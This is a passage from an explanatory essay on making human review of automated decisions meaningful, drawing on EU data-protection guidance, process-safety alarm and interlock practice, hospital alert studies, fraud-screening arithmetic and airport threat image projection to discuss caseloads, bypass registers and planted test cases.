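The EDPS argues that a decision can still be automated when a person supervises it. It gives the example of police in Durham, England, who used a program to assess suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but often followed the program. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS argues, the organisation should presume that the system is deciding alone and design its oversight accordingly. This would go further than SCHUFA, because an organisation would have to plan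 for such reliance before a court found it.

The EDPS also disputes the assumption that reviewers have the power and means to disagree. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. A system like this could have the override function that Article 14 requires, and reviewers could still rarely use it.

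Another assumption is that reviewers have "fitting intentions", meaning they try to protect the people affected. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy. In an experiment with 1,400 professionals that the EDPS cites, participants also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Article 14 covers what overseers are able to do but barely addresses the incentives their employers give them.

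The paper also rejects the assumptions that a system will hand over cases it cannot manage, that explanations always improve oversight, and that reviewers can make up for a defective system. Its examples are well-known failures, so they show how oversight can go wrong but not how often it does.

### Caseloads, review times and error rates

None of the laws described here sets a maximum caseload, a minimum review time or a required rate of error detection. Their only numerical requirement for reviewers is that two people confirm a biometric match. California normally gives insurers five business days to decide an ordinary request and 72 hours to decide an urgent one, but without a minimum review time, these deadlines only put pressure on the clinician to be quick.

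SB 1120 sets no numerical limit on how many requests a clinician may handle in a day. A clinician who handles 240 in eight hours has two minutes for each. A patient who objected would have to find out how long the clinician had spent, then argue that two minutes was not enough to consider the medical history.

Process safety has benchmarks for alarm rates, and drills can test a site's claim about how reliable its operators are. The legal requirement for "meaningful" human involvement is not specific enough to test this way.

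A single minimum review time set in law would be too long for some tasks and too short for others. The EDPS points out that checking that a picture shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is committing an offence. A reviewer could also meet the minimum by leaving the file open on the screen.

A required detection rate would fit more tasks. A regulator could require organisations to plant test cases in their reviewers' queues and report the results. The EDPS recommends a version of this, based on the fictional threats that airports insert into baggage X-rays. But planting test cases works only where the correct answer is known. A bank can create a fictional customer who is on a sanctions list, but nobody can be sure whether a rejected job applicant would have done the job well.

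The technical standards for the AI Act and the guidelines that the Commission must issue on Article 14 may provide more detail, but the standards are already late, and neither is certain to include figures.

The laws also barely address cases that no reviewer reaches. Article 22 restricts automated decisions, and on a literal reading, an applicant whose file has not been read has not received one. So an agency could comply by sending every doubtful claim to a person, even if it employed too few people to read them.

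## How can blocks and human review be combined?

Process plants often put an alarm and an interlock on the same hazard. The alarm gives an operator time to deal with the problem, and the interlock acts if the problem continues. A screening system can combine blocks and human review in a similar way. It blocks the few cases that are almost certainly bad and would do serious harm, sends the uncertain ones to a reviewer and releases the rest. This works only if the organisation decides in advance what happens when reviewers fall behind, keeps track of disabled rules and tests whether reviewers catch bad cases.

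### An early alarm and a later interlock

Suppose the liquid in a tank rises by 2 centimetres a minute and will overflow at 10 metres. Engineers could set an alarm at 9 metres, 50 minutes before the overflow, and a trip at 9.8 metres, 10 minutes before it. Bridges wants operators to respond within half the time between the alarm and the accident, which is 25 minutes. An operator who meets that limit finishes at least 15 minutes before the trip would act.

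After the alarm sounds, the operator can find the cause, send the liquid to another tank and keep the plant running. If the operator misses the alarm or cannot stop the rise, the trip closes the inlet valve. An operator who handles nine out of ten such events reduces shutdowns tenfold. The trip needs its own sensor, because a stuck gauge would otherwise disable both controls.

A suspicious payment gives no such gradual warning, so a bank has to hold it, perhaps for two hours, while a reviewer examines it.

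The plant also differs in that both its controls guard against the same overflow, so their failure probabilities multiply if the failures are independent. A screening system that sorts cases by risk usually assigns each case to only one control, so no later block stops a fraud that the reviewer misses. To get the plant's double protection, the bank would have to add a backstop that works whatever the reviewer decides, such as a daily limit on payments to a new account.

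### Block, review or release

In every million payments, the detector in the earlier payments example flags 900 of the 1,000 frauds and 19,980 honest payments. Suppose the bank automatically blocks only payments that score above a threshold reached by one honest payment in 100,000. If the scores follow the bell curves assumed earlier, the block stops about 176 frauds and 10 honest payments, so about 95% of blocked payments are fraudulent. Reviewers examine the remaining flagged payments, missing 30% of the frauds and wrongly stopping 5% of the honest payments.

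| Policy for flagged payments | Frauds that get through | Honest payments stopped | Payments to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block them all | 100 | 19,980 | 0 |
| Review them all | 370 | About 1,000 | 20,880 |
| Block the highest scores, review the rest | About 317 | About 1,010 | 20,694 |

Compared with reviewing every flag, the combined policy stops about 53 more frauds but also about 10 more honest payments. With the costs assumed earlier, the expected cost per flagged payment falls from 149 to 124.

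Under the same cost model, the bank would block any payment with a fraud probability above 5.6%, but most payments just above that limit would be legitimate. The bank has reason to set the limit much higher because it seldom knows what a wrong block costs the customer.

Very high scores are also hard to verify, since few payments receive them. A rule based on a confirmed fact, such as a payment to an account that investigators have linked to fraud, is easier to test. Even a near-certain rule justifies a block only if releasing a bad case would do more harm than holding a good one. A hospital might block a tenfold overdose of a dangerous drug but only warn about a duplicate order for vitamins.

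If the bank released the other payments without any checks, it could not tell how many frauds the detector had missed. The 979,120 unflagged payments in the example include 100 frauds, so a random sample of 3,000 would probably contain none. But about 80 of those frauds are among the 80,000 payments with scores just below the flagging threshold, and a sample of 3,000 from that group would contain three on average. The bank should still check some low-scoring payments, because a new kind of fraud may get a low score.

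### Timeouts, releases and workload

A fail-open default protects people from harm caused by delay, but it removes the control whenever reviewers are too busy. If a share *t* of flagged cases time out and go through, and reviewers miss a share *m* of the bad cases they examine, then:

effective miss rate = t + (1 − t) × m

If a fifth of cases time out and the payments are released unreviewed, reviewers who miss 30% of the fraud they check have an effective miss rate of 44%. With the costs assumed earlier, blocking all flagged payments would then be cheaper than reviewing them. A fail-closed default prevents these releases by blocking payments that time out, but a long queue then has the same effect as refusing payments in bulk.

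The default for an unanswered case should depend on which mistake is harder to undo, so a fail-open default, which lets the action proceed, suits a monthly benefit better than a large bank transfer. With either default, the system can first pass the case to a second reviewer. The 30-second timeout in Shanghai makes timeouts and approvals easy to confuse, so the system's records should distinguish them.

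**Authority to release.** If the person who triggered a block can also release it, releasing it can become a habit, as it did for some British train drivers. Requiring a third party to release it prevents this, but adds a delay and takes another person's time. The third party also has to be available and able to refuse. A release should cover only the case in question, because otherwise it becomes a way to bypass the block.

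Urgent cases need a faster route. In the Philadelphia trial, a near-hard stop delayed treatment for four patients, and a fast route could prevent such delays. The main risk is that people may start using it for ordinary cases, as nurses may do with overrides on dispensing cabinets. A hospital could reduce that risk by releasing one dose immediately and holding the rest for a pharmacist, provided a single dose is not itself dangerous. Someone should also review every urgent release afterwards, including the ones that turned out well.

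A reviewer who has information the detector lacks is less likely to be misled by the same bad data. A fraud analyst who sees only the transaction record behind the score is unlikely to notice if the record is wrong, but calling the customer could reveal the error. The call takes time, and in other settings, getting the extra information may mean intruding on people by collecting more of their personal data.

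**Caseload limits** keep reviewers from rushing when flags surge. If reviewing a payment takes five minutes, a person who spends six hours a day on reviews can handle 72. At a million payments a day, the combined policy in the table would need about 287 reviewers. A bank with only 100 would have to raise its threshold, accept more timeouts or hire more people. Without a limit, its reviewers would probably spend less than two minutes on each flagged payment.

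According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the EU allows airport security screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although little is known about how their performance changes over time. This rule is a precedent for limiting reviewers' workload, but it is weak evidence for any particular limit.

### Alarm rationalisation

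Alarm rationalisation is a review of every alarm to decide whether it deserves someone's attention. For each alarm, the team works through these steps:

1. Record the cause, meaning what could have gone wrong.
2. Record the consequence if nobody responds.
3. Record what the person should do about it.
4. Compare the time available with the time the response takes.
5. Delete the alarm if there is no useful response, or none that fits the time. If the hazard is still serious, replace the alarm with an interlock or make it sound earlier.

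A good place to begin is with the few alerts that staff override most. At the Mayo Clinic, Al Wahsh and colleagues found that 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. One warned nurses about incomplete blood transfusion records. Staff took no action 96% of the times it appeared, and the clinic's experts explained that nurses could not complete the required records during the encounter that triggered the alert. Under step 5, the alert should not have interrupted them then.

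Another alert, which prompted nurses to request a suicide assessment, needed repair instead. Nurses took no action 98% of the time, but the hazard is serious and an assessment is a useful response. The alert could appear because the patient's general problem list included a diagnosis such as depression, even if the patient had come to hospital for something else. Nurses also couldn't request the assessment from the alert itself. The clinic could therefore base the alert on the reason for admission and add a button for requesting the assessment.

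Some alerts are harder to remove. Among alerts with stable trends, the clinic's experts attributed four of the eight with the most overrides to regulatory requirements. A hospital may still be able to change how such alerts appear. A clinician interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* suggested grouping non-urgent alerts so that staff could deal with them together. The clinician also wanted nurses to order antiseptic wipes themselves, so that doctors would no longer get the alert about missing wipes.

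The same method works for a screening flag. Suppose a bank flags a customer's first payment to a new account when it comes from an unfamiliar device. The times below are illustrative.

| Item | Entry for the flag |
|---|---|
| Cause | A thief has taken over the account, or the customer has a new phone |
| Consequence | The money leaves and the bank may not recover it |
| Response | Call the customer on a number the bank had before the device appeared, then release or cancel the payment |
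| Time available | Two hours before the payment leaves |
| Time needed | 40 minutes in the queue and 10 minutes for the call |
| Decision | Keep the flag |

The response takes 50 minutes, which is within half the time available. If the bank sent payments instantly, the flag would reach the reviewer too late to stop the money. The bank would then have to hold the payment automatically or stop treating the flag as an alarm. It would face the same choice if the queue grew to three hours, so it should repeat the exercise when workloads change.

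Before switching on a new flag, the bank can run it silently to see how often it would appear. The Boston hospital in the interview study does this with new alerts, usually for a few weeks and sometimes up to a month. A silent run can reveal that a flag would appear more often than expected, but it cannot show how reviewers would respond.

### Managing bypasses

Screening rules sometimes need to be turned off temporarily. A bank might disable a rule about unusually large payments while companies pay annual bonuses, because the rule would flag thousands of legitimate transfers.

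A register of bypasses makes people less likely to forget to turn a rule back on. Each entry should record the rule, why it was disabled, who authorised this, when the bypass starts and expires, and who is responsible for restoring the rule. Kemble describes similar requirements in the international alarm standard. If operators temporarily suppress a safety-critical alarm, the site must follow set rules for authorising and reauthorising the suppression and keep an audit trail.

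In software, the expiry can be automatic, with the rule coming back into force at the set time unless someone authorises an extension. This guards against forgetfulness but could restore a faulty rule that suddenly blocks thousands of good cases, so the system should warn the person responsible beforehand. That person should also run a test case through the rule after it is restored, because passing an earlier test doesn't show that it still works. The Buncefield switch was disabled after it had passed its tests.

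A compensating measure provides some protection in the meantime. For the bonus payments, reviewers could call each company whose total is well above last year's. If the rule is off for a fraction *q* of the time, then:

effective PFD = q × PFD of the temporary measure + (1 − q) × PFD of the rule

The interlock in an earlier example had a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01, but being out of service for three months of the year raised its effective PFD to 0.26. If staff reviewed decisions during those months and missed 30% of hazards, the effective PFD would fall to about 0.08. The review would take staff time, which gives the organisation a reason to end the bypass promptly.

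Permanent exemptions are also bypasses, so they belong in the register. If a trusted customer's payments skip the fraud check, a thief who takes over that customer's account can skip it too.

### Planted cases

Engineers test an interlock by creating the condition that should trigger it. They can test a reviewer in the same way, by planting a case with a known answer. Airports do this with threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The software records whether the screener reports the item. A screener who reports it learns immediately that it was fictional, then inspects the image of the bag again without it. Airports typically add these items to the images of 1% to 4% of bags.

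Unlike the card drills in chemical plants, planted cases also test whether people notice the problem.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their bags. Screeners whose detection rate for planted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

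The scores still overstated screeners' performance, since screeners found a smaller share of the items in the covert tests (79%) than of the planted images. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study in which screeners judged about a third of an airport's planted images to be unrealistic. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger also warn that artificial-looking images may undermine the method. Reviewers could similarly recognize a fictional benefit claim if its details were too tidy.

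Planting cases may also improve detection by making bad cases less rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes an experiment in which 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. In the ordinary condition, 10% of 250 displays contained a T. In the other condition, the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, either scattered among the 250 or grouped in the middle. With these added, students found significantly more of the Ts in the original displays, with no significant rise in false alarms. Scattering and grouping worked about equally well.

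In later experiments in the series, the benefit was greatest for targets that closely resembled the planted ones. Planting stolen-card cases might therefore do little to help reviewers find false identities. The added displays made up a sixth of the total, several times the usual share at airports, so the benefit may be smaller at realistic rates.

Other studies are less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites earlier research that tested seven measures for improving detection of rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. Double screening is a demanding comparison, so test cases might still help someone working alone.

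Caruso and colleagues explain that feedback on every case can make people more reluctant to report a target, because most of it confirms that nothing was there. Feedback given only during periods with many targets can have the opposite effect. An organisation could therefore give feedback on planted cases without confirming each ordinary case that a reviewer correctly passed. However, Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who learns that a suspicious item was not planted may wrongly assume the bag is safe.

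### How many planted cases are enough?

Suppose a bank wants to show with 95% confidence that a reviewer misses fewer than 10% of planted frauds. If the true miss rate were exactly 10%, the chance of catching all of *n* independent cases would be 0.9ⁿ. That falls below 5% at 29 cases:

0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.052

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

A reviewer who catches 29 out of 29 therefore passes. NASA uses the same minimum to test whether an inspector can find small cracks in spacecraft parts (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021, *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration*).

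But one miss is enough to fail this test, so many good reviewers would fail it. A larger test can allow some misses and still give 95% confidence. The last column gives the chance of passing for a reviewer whose true miss rate is 5%.

| Planted frauds | Most misses allowed | Chance that a reviewer who misses 5% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% |
| 46 | 1 | 32% |
| 61 | 2 | 41% |
| 103 | 5 | 59% |
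| 131 | 7 | 67% |

The last row matches the 131 alarm drills that Bridges proposes for a chemical plant. If 3% of a reviewer's 72 daily cases were planted frauds, the reviewer would take about 12 working weeks to see 131 of them. A bank could get a result sooner by testing the whole team together, but a good average might hide one very poor reviewer.

Even 131 cases may be too few to compare individuals. At the airport, each screener needed roughly 100 planted images before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners rather than chance. Buser and colleagues recommend reaching at least 80% before requiring a screener to retrain. Reaching 80% took 159 to 324 images, depending on the period.

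The calculation also assumes that the planted cases are alike. NASA's test covers a single size of crack, and Bridges would test dissimilar alarms in separate groups. A bank that planted 100 stolen-card frauds and three false identities would learn almost nothing about how well it catches false identities.

It also needs planted cases with nothing wrong. As Koshti and colleagues point out, an inspector who reports a flaw every time will find every flaw. The airport data can't show whether this happened, because they don't include usable false alarm rates. A reviewer who blocked every payment would pass every test in the table, so the bank should set a separate limit on how many planted honest payments a reviewer may stop.

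### What override rates can hide

Suppose software at each of two agencies recommends refusing 1,000 benefit claims, and reviewers at each agency overturn 20 of those recommendations. At the first agency, only those 20 were wrong, while at the second, 200 were wrong. Both agencies have an override rate of 2%, but the second wrongly refuses 180 people. Planting claims that deserve approval among the recommended refusals would reveal the difference, because reviewers at the first agency would approve nearly all of them and reviewers at the second would approve very few.

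A low override rate is a bad sign if most flags are false. In the payments example, a perfect reviewer would release 95.7% of the flagged payments. A reviewer who released only 5% would stop thousands of legitimate payments.

A high override rate can be misleading too. The Mayo Clinic's most frequently overridden alerts had an average override rate of about 95%, and its experts mostly blamed poor design, awkward timing and regulatory requirements. If the clinic deleted the 11 worst alerts, overrides would fall by nearly half even if no one became more careful.

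Even the detection rate for planted cases can be misleading once people get used to the test. At the airport, the average rate rose above 90% over the four years. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become better at finding weapons or had learned to recognise the stored images. They advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average approaches 90%.
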